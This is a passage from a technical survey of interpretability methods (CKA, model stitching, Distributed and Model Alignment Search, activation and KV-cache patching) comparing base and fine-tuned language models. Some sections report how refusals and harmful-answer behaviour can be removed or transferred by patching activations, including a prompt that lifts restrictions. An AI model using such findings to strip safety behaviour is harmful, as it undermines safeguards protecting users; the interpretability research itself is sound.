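Computing CKA takes much less work than building a transplant, since it only requires recording both models' activations on the same inputs, so engineers sometimes use it as a substitute. *ReStNet* (2025), a system that stitches networks together for small connected devices, treats the CKA between two layers as a measure of their functional similarity. On that assumption, a low score at layer 12 would predict that exchanging the layer-12 states of the base and fine-tuned models changes the answer to the lock-picking request. The experiments below give little support for this prediction, because many transplants work despite low scores and some fail despite high ones.

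### Low scores and successful stitches

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the problem by appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation $\phi$, which gives a longer representation $\phi'$. A stitching map can discard the noise, so $\phi'$ works exactly as well as $\phi$ in any recipient, but the CKA between the two is lower than 1. If the noise coordinates are independent with variance 1, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of $\phi$, then over many inputs

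$$\mathrm{CKA}(\phi,\phi') = \frac{\lVert C\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert C\rVert_F^2 + 1000}}.$$

This is 0.25 for a $\phi$ with 64 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and 0.58 for one with 512. The stitching penalty is zero in both cases.

Their trained networks showed similar mismatches:

| How the two networks differ | CKA | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | varies, sometimes 0 | at most 3 points of added error |
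| Training with or without labels | 0.35 to 0.9 | at most 5 points of added error |
| Amount of training data | as low as 0 | layers trained on more data improve the other network |
| Width | as low as 0.7 | the wider network's layers improve the narrower one |

The second row probably combines two experiments. The CKA range comes from small networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the penalty did not exceed 3 points at any layer, and the 5-point limit seems to include larger networks trained on ImageNet. The two methods did not always conflict, since both rated the early layers of a trained network as similar to those of an untrained one.

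Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks trained with and without labels differ only superficially, in directions that classification does not need. The useless coordinates fit this explanation, but the stitches between colour and digit classifiers in the previous section suggest that the two networks could instead rely on different features. In that case, the low CKA would reflect a real difference between the representations, even though it does not predict the result of the stitch.

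Csiszárik and colleagues initialized a stitching map with the least-squares map at the third layer of Tiny-10, then trained it on the recipient's outputs. During training, they repeatedly computed the CKA between the converted activations and the recipient's own. Over ten runs, CKA varied widely, and on average it fell as the stitched model improved.

In a second experiment they stitched a trained ResNet to itself. The map started as the identity, so CKA began at 1 and accuracy matched the intact network's. They then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving the network's performance. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 when they stitched separately trained ResNets, and accuracy hardly changed. The result shows only that such maps exist, since the training deliberately searched for one. Klabunde and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers modified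 several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, again with almost no effect on the models' behavior.

### High scores and failed transfers

A transplant without a map can fail even when CKA is 1, because rotating the activations leaves the score unchanged but can make them unusable for the recipient's upper layers. A fitted map can undo the rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when linear CKA is close to 1, a rotation or reflection and a single change of scale closely align the two sets of activations. However, a good fit by a more general linear map does not imply a high CKA. Almudévar and Ortega also found that CKA correlates strongly with how well maps limited to rotation and scaling align two representations. CKA is therefore a reasonable guide to how well such maps will fit, but the small remaining error may still change the decision.

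Network P from the background section, which represents a prompt as $(10e, m)$ and refuses when $m$ is positive, is an extreme case. Setting the second number to 0 removes every refusal, but the CKA between the old and new representations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}} \approx 0.99995,$$

because CKA depends on the squares of the two coordinates' variances, 100 and 1.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, found a comparable mismatch between two networks trained to decide whether a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collision, came from a top quark. The recipient, ParT, reads every particle in the jet. The donor has the same architecture but reads a record of how the jet split, which follows only the harder branch at each split and omits most of the jet's radiation. Rai and Ganguly later trained a second donor on the full record.

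The metric was background rejection, the average number of other jets for each one mistaken for a top-quark jet, at the threshold that accepts half the top-quark jets. Intact ParT scored 291. The table gives results for cuts after the first and fifth of six blocks.

| Donor's input | CKA with ParT, block 1 | CKA with ParT, block 5 | Stitched rejection, block 1 | Stitched rejection, block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
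| Harder branch only | 0.76 | 0.93 | 128 | 136 |
| Full record | 0.75 | 0.96 | 134 | 242 |

With the first donor, CKA rose considerably with depth while rejection barely changed. At block 5, the two donors' CKA scores differed by only 0.03, but the second donor's rejection was nearly twice as high. The block 5 results are more reliable, because even ParT stitched to itself kept only 29% of its rejection at block 1, but 93% at block 5.

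One or two directions account for most of the variance in each network's representation, so CKA probably reflects little more than the broad separation between top-quark jets and the rest. The first donor's weakness affects far fewer jets. At block 5, its stitched model wrongly accepted only about 0.5% of the background jets that ParT rejected, but that lowered rejection from 291 to 136.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) looked for cases where language models have similar activations but different outputs. They patched activations between two contexts within one model, so their results are only indirect evidence about transplants from one model to another. For words such as "bank", they compared the residual stream in two sentences that use the word in different senses. They also applied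 the model's output weights to each layer's state to see which next token that state favoured.

In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance between the two states rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in late layers. The divergence between the predictions kept rising across these layers, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. Scott and colleagues also swapped the states between contexts in GPT-2. After swaps in early layers, about 34% of the ten most likely next tokens matched the context that supplied the state, compared with about 97% after swaps in late layers.

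The states can therefore move closer together while the predictions move apart, but the evidence for "similar activations, different outputs" is modest. In GPT-2, the late states were still more than twice as far apart as the early ones. If the experimenters read the prediction at the patched position, late patches are also almost guaranteed to succeed, because few layers remain to bring in information from the rest of the sentence. One of their example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", raises further doubt. These models process text from left to right, so the state at "bank" should be identical in both sentences, and swapping it could not change anything.

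### Scores and behaviour across many networks

Individual mismatches do not show how often similarity scores are misleading. Two benchmarks address this by testing whether networks with less similar representations also behave more differently, though neither uses transplants.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the best-performing representation in each collection as a reference and correlated the other representations' distance from it with the gap in performance. The table shows rank correlations for CKA, projection-weighted CCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best rotation or reflection. All rows except the last concern BERT, an early transformer language model.

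| What varies | Measure of performance | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | probe for sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | probe for sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | accuracy on sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
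| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Training seed (ResNet-14) | accuracy on corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | not computed |

The scores worked well when the representations came from different depths. They were almost useless in the last three rows, where complete models were trained identically except for their seeds and varied in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Those rows most resemble the case of two finished models that disagree on particular prompts.

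CKA's score is lower in the second row because large directions dominate CKA, as in the example of network P. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of them before the difference measured by CKA exceeded the difference between two ordinary training runs. By then a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%).

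*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks (which classify items by their links to others). In the results it presents in detail, CKA's rank correlation with differences in the networks' output probabilities was 0.58 for a graph network, 0.48 for BERT and 0.30 for a ResNet-18, while the best measures reached 0.63, 0.56 and 0.45. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was weaker for the graph network (0.27) and BERT (−0.06) but slightly stronger for the ResNet-18 (0.36). No measure did best everywhere, and over all the tests CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

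Another of the benchmark's tests shows that similarity scores can detect the kind of difference that accurate stitches between colour and digit classifiers had concealed. The researchers trained groups of networks on data containing artificial shortcuts, which revealed the correct label more reliably for some groups than for others, and then compared the networks on inputs with random shortcuts. CKA's score for separating the groups was a perfect 1.00 for the ResNet-18 and the graph network, but only 0.38 for BERT. However, all the prediction and shortcut tests used the last hidden layer, and differences in output can also arise in the classifier that follows it.

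### Comparing flagged and unflagged layers

A more direct test uses similarity scores to predict which layers matter, then patches those layers and some others for comparison. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did this within 17 individual language models, comparing each model with and without a system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. Their procedure has four steps:

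1. They compute the CKA between the model's activations with and without the prompt, average it over 100 queries, and flag layers that score below 0.95.
2. They run the model with the prompt on ten coding queries, but replace the activations at the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from a run without the prompt.
3. They repeat this for the five layers with the highest CKA.
4. They measure how much each replacement changes the fraction of output lines that look like code. A model passes if the change from patching the low-CKA layers is more than 0.01 larger than the change from patching the high-CKA layers.

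Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, patching the low-CKA layers changed the fraction by more than 0.42, while patching the high-CKA layers changed it by less than 0.03.

The pass threshold is very low, at one line in a hundred on only ten queries. The largest models passed easily, but a small model could pass by chance. Some models also had too few flagged layers for the intended comparison. Averaged over the 20 prompts, only about one layer scored below 0.95 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and in SmolLM2-1.7B (the model that failed), so most of the five supposedly affected layers may not have qualified.

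A more serious problem is that the two sets of patches probably change the activations by different amounts. Patching where CKA is low usually changes them more, and a large enough change can disrupt the output regardless of its direction. The code measure cannot distinguish this disruption from a return to how the model behaves without the prompt.

The coding queries also don't test the study's main claim about safety. Prompts that assigned the model a persona lowered CKA below 0.95 in 50.3% of layers on average, compared with 7.3% for safety prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions barely alter the model's computation. However, a linear probe identified the type of prompt with at least 85% accuracy at every layer of the 14 smaller models, and a small component of the activations can be enough to determine whether a model refuses. To test the claim, they would have to patch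 the layers where CKA stayed at or above 0.95, using requests that the safety prompt causes the model to refuse.

They also found that restrictive safety prompts and a prompt that removed all restrictions had nearly identical CKA profiles across layers, with a mean correlation of 0.997. They interpret this as evidence that both kinds of prompt use the same pathways. But each profile measures only how far a prompt moves the activations from their values without it, and two prompts could move them equally far in opposite directions.

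The same design works for the base and fine-tuned models. The experimenter computes the CKA between the two models at each layer, then patches one layer at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model, using requests that the two models answer differently. It is best to transplant only what each layer adds to the residual stream, and to compute CKA on those additions too, to avoid counting earlier layers' additions again. The outcomes should be the transfer share and the number of answers that match neither model.

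To control for the size of the patch, the experimenter can add a random vector of the same length as the difference between the donor's and recipient's contributions. If this changes the answers as often as the real patch does, size alone may explain the effect. Flagged and unflagged layers should also come from similar depths, because a patch near the output leaves fewer layers to alter or cancel it. Plotting CKA against transfer share for every layer is more informative than comparing two averages, which could hide a single unflagged layer that turns the lock-picking explanation into a refusal.

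## Transplanting only what the decision uses

Transplanting the whole residual stream also moves information that the donor's own upper layers ignore. If the base model receives the fine-tuned model's state and then refuses to explain how to pick a lock, the refusal may depend on information that played no part in the fine-tuned model's own refusal. A learned stitching map makes this more likely, because the map is trained to pass on any useful information, whether or not the donor uses it.

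### Information that the donor ignores

The behavioural null space consists of the changes to a state that leave the output as it was. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define it for a function $\psi$, such as all the layers above a cut, and a set $X$ of activations:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(h+v) = \psi(h) \ \text{ for every } h \in X \,\}.$$

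Adding a vector to the input of a single weight matrix leaves the output unchanged if the matrix multiplies that vector to zero. For a stack of layers, whether a change affects the output also depends on the input $X$, so a change that has no effect on the inputs an experimenter tried may still have an effect on other inputs.

A variant of the earlier shapes example shows how a map can exploit the null space. The task is again to determine whether two shapes, coded $u$ and $v$, match. The donor represents the pair as three numbers, $(u, v, uv)$. Its upper layers compute the answer from the first two and don't use the third, so every vector $(0, 0, c)$ lies in the null space. The recipient represents the pair as a single number and outputs "same" when that number is positive.

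The map $T(h) = h_3$ produces a stitched model that agrees with the donor on all four inputs. Setting $h_3$ to 0 does not change the donor's answers, but then no affine map can get more than three of the four inputs right. The stitch worked only because of a number that the donor does not use, so its success is not evidence of how the donor reaches its answer.

### Interchange interventions and Distributed Alignment Search

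To move only the relevant part of a state, an experimenter has to find that part, and it rarely coincides with particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method for finding it within a single model. DAS uses interchange interventions, another name for activation patching between two inputs, and learns which part of the state to exchange.

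The experimenter starts from a hypothesis in the form of a simple program that solves the task using named variables, such as a count. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates the state $h$ into $z = Qh$, whose first $k$ coordinates should hold the variable. A diagonal matrix $D$, the mask, has ones in those $k$ places and zeros elsewhere. With $h^d$ from the donor run and $h^r$ from the recipient run, the swapped state is

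$$\hat h = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Qh^{r} + D\,Qh^{d}\big).$$

The experimenter freezes the model and trains $Q$ on counterfactual targets, which are the outputs the program would give if the variable took its value from the donor run and everything else stayed the same. If the count is five in the donor run and three in the recipient run, the model should continue the recipient run with a count of five. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of held-out swaps after which the model gives the target output.

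Because only $k$ coordinates are transplanted, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, trains only the $k$ vectors that define them. The version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to use.

The original experiments found perfect alignments for networks that judged simple equality and entailment between words. But the subspace for entailment could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the individual words. A perfect IIA therefore does not show that a subspace holds only the hypothesised variable.

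### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended DAS to swaps between models, which the paper calls source and target. For a donor $f$ and a recipient $g$, the method has five steps:

1. Each model gets its own invertible alignment, $Q_f$ or $Q_g$, an orthogonal matrix multiplied by one number that allows for differences in scale.
2. The first $k$ coordinates after alignment form a shared subspace, in which a given value should have the same meaning for both models. The remaining coordinates hold whatever else each model's state contains.
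3. The donor processes an input $x'$ and the recipient an input $x$. The experimenter gives the recipient the donor's shared coordinates and reverses the recipient's alignment:

$$\hat h^{g} = Q_g^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_g h^{g}(x) + D\,Q_f h^{f}(x')\big).$$

4. The recipient continues from $\hat h^g$, and training adjusts the alignments to bring its output closer to a counterfactual target $y$.
5. The experimenter measures IIA on held-out pairs of inputs.

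The target $y$ depends on what the shared subspace should hold. If it should hold everything that affects behaviour, $y$ is the donor's continuation. If it should hold one variable, a program supplies $y$, and the two models can have different tasks. For example, if the donor has counted five objects and the recipient reports remainders after division by 4, the patched recipient should answer 1.

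Unlike in cross-model activation patching, the two inputs usually differ, which makes it possible to test two models that never disagree.

Training averages the loss over every ordered pair of models, including each model paired with itself. For $N$ models,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(Q_i, Q_j),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(Q_i, Q_j)$ is the loss when model $i$ receives a state from model $j$. Two models give four directions, and Grant reports the IIA of the worst.

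If $k$ covers the whole state, $D$ is the identity matrix and the swap reduces to $\hat h^g = Q_g^{-1}Q_f h^f(x')$, which is an ordinary stitch with an invertible map. The method's only advantage is then less computation, since ten models need ten alignments instead of ninety one-way stitching maps.

### Why four directions are stricter than one

To see what the additional directions test, suppose that in the shapes example the alignments match the donor's unused third number with the recipient's only number, and that every pair of inputs is equally likely.

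| Swap | Effect | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Donor → recipient | the recipient gives the donor's answer | 100% |
| Recipient → recipient | the second run gives the first run's answer | 100% |
| Recipient → donor | none, because the donor never reads the third number | 50% |
| Donor → donor | none, for the same reason | 50% |

One-way stitching covers only the first row. The lowest score, 50%, is chance level for two possible answers, and it correctly shows that the donor does not use the aligned number.

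Swaps within a model are informative only when the shared subspace is small, because replacing a model's whole state always transfers the answer. Grant describes the within-model terms as a soft constraint and does not claim that they remove all irrelevant activity.

Success in every direction also does not show that two models use the same features of the input. Smith and colleagues stitched colour and digit classifiers, each of which needs only ten clusters of states, one per class. An alignment that paired the clusters could succeed in all four directions if rotation and rescaling brought each pair close enough together.

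### Counting networks

Grant tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a state from one symbol to the next, and on two-layer transformers. In the main task, a network receives 1 to 20 object symbols and a trigger, then must produce the same number of response symbols and stop. In the modulo task, the correct number of responses is the remainder when the object count is divided by 4, and in the rounding task it is the multiple of 3 nearest to the object count. All the networks exceeded 99.99% accuracy before the analysis. A swap counted as correct only if the network then got every predictable symbol right.

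GRUs trained from different seeds aligned well at both the input embeddings and the hidden state. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a relative of CKA that correlates two models' tables of distances between inputs, gave a low score for the embeddings. This is a weak example of another low similarity score despite a successful transplant, because RSA compared only the rank order of the distances. When Grant correlated the distances themselves, the score rose almost to its maximum.

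Between GRUs and transformers, by contrast, RSA and CKA suggested more similarity in the hidden states than the low IIA did. A GRU stores its running count in the state, whereas earlier work had found that these transformers recompute the count at each step from the preceding symbols. Replacing the state at one position therefore does not change the count that the transformer uses later. The low IIA reflects a real difference in how the two networks maintain the count across steps, but it does not show that they encode the number differently. For such cases, Grant also describes a stepwise version that swaps the states at every position up to a chosen point.

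For two GRUs trained on the main task, DAS and Model Alignment Search could transfer the behaviour through as few as 4 of the 128 dimensions, while stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2. Grant explains the gap by writing a stitching map $W$ in the aligned coordinates:

$$z^g = Q_g W Q_f^{-1} z^f.$$

This product can give weight to coordinates of $z^f$ that the donor ignores. Stitching also overwrites the recipient's whole state, so the map needs to find only one workable state for each behaviour, whereas a partial swap has to work with whatever values the recipient's other coordinates have.

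The result fits this explanation but does not confirm that the stitch used the donor's null space. The comparison also favours stitching, because stitching's score comes from the one direction used in training, while the other method's score is the worst of four. Removing the donor's unused directions before fitting the stitch would be a more direct test.

DAS could align each of the main-task, modulo and rounding GRUs with a single count variable, but the counts transferred less well between tasks than within a task. A modulo network may not need to distinguish 2 from 6, since both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. If it doesn't distinguish them, its state lacks the information a main-task network needs to produce the correct one.

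Another comparison used GRUs that performed chains of additions and subtractions. Their count of remaining operations aligned well with the count in main-task GRUs, but their running total aligned less well. Restricting the totals to 1 to 10, the same range as the count of remaining operations, raised the score considerably but did not close the gap. The difference in range therefore explains only part of the mismatch, and these networks may use different representations for a number they count down and a number they calculate with.

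### Toxic and non-toxic fine-tunes

The one test on a larger model is closer to the lock-picking case. Grant fine-tuned copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on either toxic or non-toxic text, with three seeds for each. Each fine-tuned model then added 64 tokens to each of 1,000 short prompts, half of them toxic. The swaps replaced states at every position up to a random point, and the target was the text the donor wrote after that point. IIA here measures how many individual tokens the recipient predicted correctly.

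Toxic models aligned better with each other than with non-toxic models, but non-toxic models aligned no better with each other than with toxic ones. Grant suggests comparing a new model with models already known to be toxic or non-toxic, and calls the experiment a proof of principle.

The test would be one-sided as a diagnosis. Clearly higher scores with the toxic group would be a warning, but equal scores could mean either that the new model is harmless or that the alignment missed the relevant difference. The "toxic" label was also broad, covering attempts to get around a model's safeguards and any response that human raters had liked less than an alternative. And if the toxic models wrote more predictable text, their token scores could be higher without any closer match between their internal states.

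### A model that cannot be intervened on

Researchers who compare a network with a brain can usually record from the brain but not write new states into it. Without swaps into the inaccessible model, training an alignment gives no direct evidence about which of that model's directions affect its behavior. Grant simulated this by treating one of two GRUs as inaccessible during training. The resulting alignments worked for swaps out of that GRU but worked poorly for swaps into it.

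The remedy uses what the paper calls counterfactual latent vectors. If a swap should leave the inaccessible model with a count of five, the experimenter finds a recorded state $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ in which that model had counted five, and adds a loss that pulls the swapped state towards it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

With this auxiliary loss, swaps into the inaccessible GRU worked better than with ordinary stitching or with a map fitted only to the recorded states. Swaps in the other direction still matched the standard method. The reported advantage is probably optimistic because Grant chose the training step by its IIA for swaps into the supposedly inaccessible model, which an experimenter without access could not measure. Grant acknowledges that confirming an alignment with a brain would require stimulating it.

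### Patches that act through dormant directions

Restricting a swap to a learned subspace introduces a risk that whole-state transplants do not have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

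Suppose the recipient run has $x=1$ and the donor run has $x=5$. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the recipient's state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because variation in the disconnected coordinate activates the dormant one. The third coordinate does not change, so the patch has not moved the signal, even though the output is the same as if it had.

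Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model's task is to predict the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. They used DAS to find a direction that carries the order of the names, then measured the percentage by which patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means the average preference is gone, and a larger one means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

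| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the multilayer perceptron | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

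The second row is suspicious because patching a single direction had a large effect, while replacing all the activations had no effect of the expected sign. A direction in the multilayer perceptron can easily have a disconnected part, since the output weights ignore at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this problem.

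In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and treat such effects as facts about the geometry of distributed representations. They argue that good directions would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the copying network, the third coordinate obviously carries the signal, but they calculate that it keeps only 20% of its effect under this test, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

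That figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled after the disconnected part is removed. Removing that part shortens the vector to a length of 0.45, and Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1 first, as in the implementation they criticise, raises the output to 5, which is the complete effect. They expect rescaling to increase the loss of effect, but here it removes the loss. Because the output in this network depends on only one direction, rescaling also gives the suspect direction its full effect, so the toy example cannot show whether the test works.

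Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves 91.6% of these problems, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so a patch to one of them that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes an answer. Both sides accept that patching a learned subspace can have an effect that patching the whole component does not.

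Model Alignment Search can have the same problem, and its within-model swaps do not rule it out, because the misleading patch in the copying network also happens within a single model. A simple check is to transplant the whole component as well. If a subspace from the fine-tuned model makes the base model refuse but the whole component does not, patching the subspace may have created a pathway that neither model normally uses.

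### Swapped states that no input produces

Mixing coordinates from two real states can also produce a state unlike either. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from a state at $(r, 0)$ and the second from one at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Only shapes that are boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this. Three kinds of intervention on trained models, including the version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace, produced states that were further from the natural ones than samples of natural states were from each other.

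Whether a deviation matters depends on the claim. A deviation inside the behavioural null space doesn't undermine a claim about the output, but it may invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer. Other deviations can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and shifted B's states by the average difference between the classes. The network then answered "A" every time, but for one of the two B inputs it did so only because of a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural state.

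The same shift can have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended network, the answer becomes a third class, C, when a number $c$ from the context exceeds a threshold, which is 0.75 for the shifted state and 1.25 for a natural state. An experimenter who tested only small values of $c$ would conclude that the intervention was safe.

Grant and colleagues adapted the loss on counterfactual latent vectors to keep swapped states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss reduced the deviation from natural states without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, training on a modified version of the loss alone cut the deviation from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 99.9%, compared with 99.7%. Alignments with smaller deviations also transferred better to classes left out of training. A smaller deviation lowers the risk of an abnormal pathway but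 does not rule one out, so swaps still need to be tested in varied contexts.

### Alignments that can fit anything

The definition of Model Alignment Search permits any invertible alignment, but Grant's experiments use only rotations, reflections and changes of scale. Some restriction is necessary because unrestricted invertible maps can perfectly align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for it, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The main assumptions are that every input leaves a distinct state at each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

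Under these assumptions, the state identifies the input, so the map can convert the state into whatever variables the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can return a state that produces the required answer. The alignment then fits every intervention, even if the network computes its answers in a completely different way from the algorithm.

The problem also arises with maps that researchers can train. Sutter and colleagues aligned Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for the same kind of name problem as in the GPT-2 experiment. A flexible non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores during training rose roughly in step with its ability. This makes linear maps more credible, though even they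 sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

Two checks used for stitching therefore apply here as well. Researchers can repeat the alignment on untrained models and test it on unfamiliar material. The non-linear maps failed the second check when the sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Neither check resolves the dilemma when a linear alignment fails, because the two models may still share the information, with at least one encoding it non-linearly.

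## Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version

A learned map or alignment can add information that was not in the original activations. An experimenter patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version can usually avoid this problem by copying the activations unchanged.

### Why the activations are compatible

Independently trained networks differ in the order of their neurons and in the directions that later layers read from the residual stream. Fine-tuning starts with both already set by pretraining. Rotating the whole stream would not change the loss, so the gradient does not push the weights towards a rotation.

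This makes compatibility likely but does not guarantee it. Prakash and colleagues found that activations from fine-tuned models worked in the base model, and remarked that fine-tuning could have moved the same information into other directions or changed its scale. To test for a rotation, Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured the effect of a transplant in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, then fitted an orthogonal map on half of the prompts and repeated the measurement on the other half with the map applied. The average effect was 1.609 logits without the map and 1.615 with it. This rules out a rotation of the whole space as an explanation, although fine-tuning could still have moved individual pieces of information.

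Models of different sizes need a map, even within one family. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) inserted states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, whose activation vectors are longer. The larger model's prompt repeated words, which encouraged it to output whatever token the inserted state represented. With an affine map fitted for each pair of layers, its top token matched the smaller model's prediction in up to about 70% of cases. For two Pythia models the figure was about 80%. The remaining mismatches are hard to interpret, because the map may have lost the information or the larger model may have been unable to use it.

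Patching without a learned map copies the donor's activations into the recipient unchanged, so neither a training target nor a badly trained map can affect the result. Information also stays in the same directions as in the donor. But a direction that has no effect in the donor may still affect the recipient, and the copied state may be out-of-distribution for the recipient.

### Checking that the hybrid still works

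Perplexity on ordinary text is a simple test for damage. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. If the base model scores 8 and the fine-tuned model 9, a hybrid that scores 60 is damaged, and a change in its answers says little about the donor.

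The first and last possible cuts provide another check. In the stitched model $g_{>i} \circ f_{\le i}$, a cut before the first layer gives the recipient and a cut after the last gives the donor, apart from any differences in the input embeddings, final normalisation or output weights. The behaviour should therefore change from the recipient's to the donor's as the cut moves from the first layer to the last. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) builds such hybrids from pretrained and fine-tuned speech models at every cut through their 28 or 36 layers, using each model in turn for the lower layers.

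A control task shows whether a patch leaves unrelated abilities intact. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) transplants attention patterns between training checkpoints to study how cues in a prompt bias a model's answer. The control was a set of questions without a cue, which the models still answered correctly when the researchers swapped the layers they considered responsible for the bias. Patching a model's own state back into it should change nothing, and in Zhou's experiments this reproduced the original logits exactly.

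### What each direction tests

In cross-model patching, both models process the same prompt, including any system prompt and formatting tokens, so any difference between their states comes from their weights. Patching a state from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether that state is sufficient for the new behaviour, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

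In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) patched in both directions to test whether fine-tuning changes how a model processes a prompt or how it writes the answer. They exchanged the key-value cache, which stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier position in every attention layer. The keys help determine where a new position attends, and the values contain the information it collects. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can influence later ones only through these vectors.

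They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to otherwise frozen weights. Then they exchanged the cache for all of the prompt except its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the generated answer. Each model wrote 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts per task. The results fall into four groups:

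| | The fine-tuned model loses the behaviour with the base cache | It keeps the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **The base model gains the behaviour with the fine-tuned cache** | answering in German or in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, endorsing false claims, giving harmful answers, reasoning step by step (Qwen) | reasoning step by step (Llama) |
| **It does not gain the behaviour** | giving harmful answers (Qwen, without the last prompt token) | extracting data records, parsing sentences into a formal structure, phonetic transcription |

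Some of these effects, including phonetic transcription, transferred only in part. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 7.2% of general questions, while the base model gave none. With the fine-tuned model's complete cache, the base model gave harmful answers to 4.8%, a transfer share of 67%.

The behaviours that transferred were mostly ones the models could already produce when prompted to. The fine-tuned cache may therefore act like an instruction, whereas new skills need the fine-tuned weights while the model generates the answer. Loos and Eberle traced much of the effect to a few positions, especially formatting tokens and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could use them to influence any answer.

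Patching rarely made the text incoherent, except on the parsing task, where fine-tuned models with a complete base cache fell into repetitive loops in 17 to 41% of answers. Part of the accuracy loss on this task came from damage caused by patching, which accuracy alone can't distinguish from the loss of a skill that depended on the cache.

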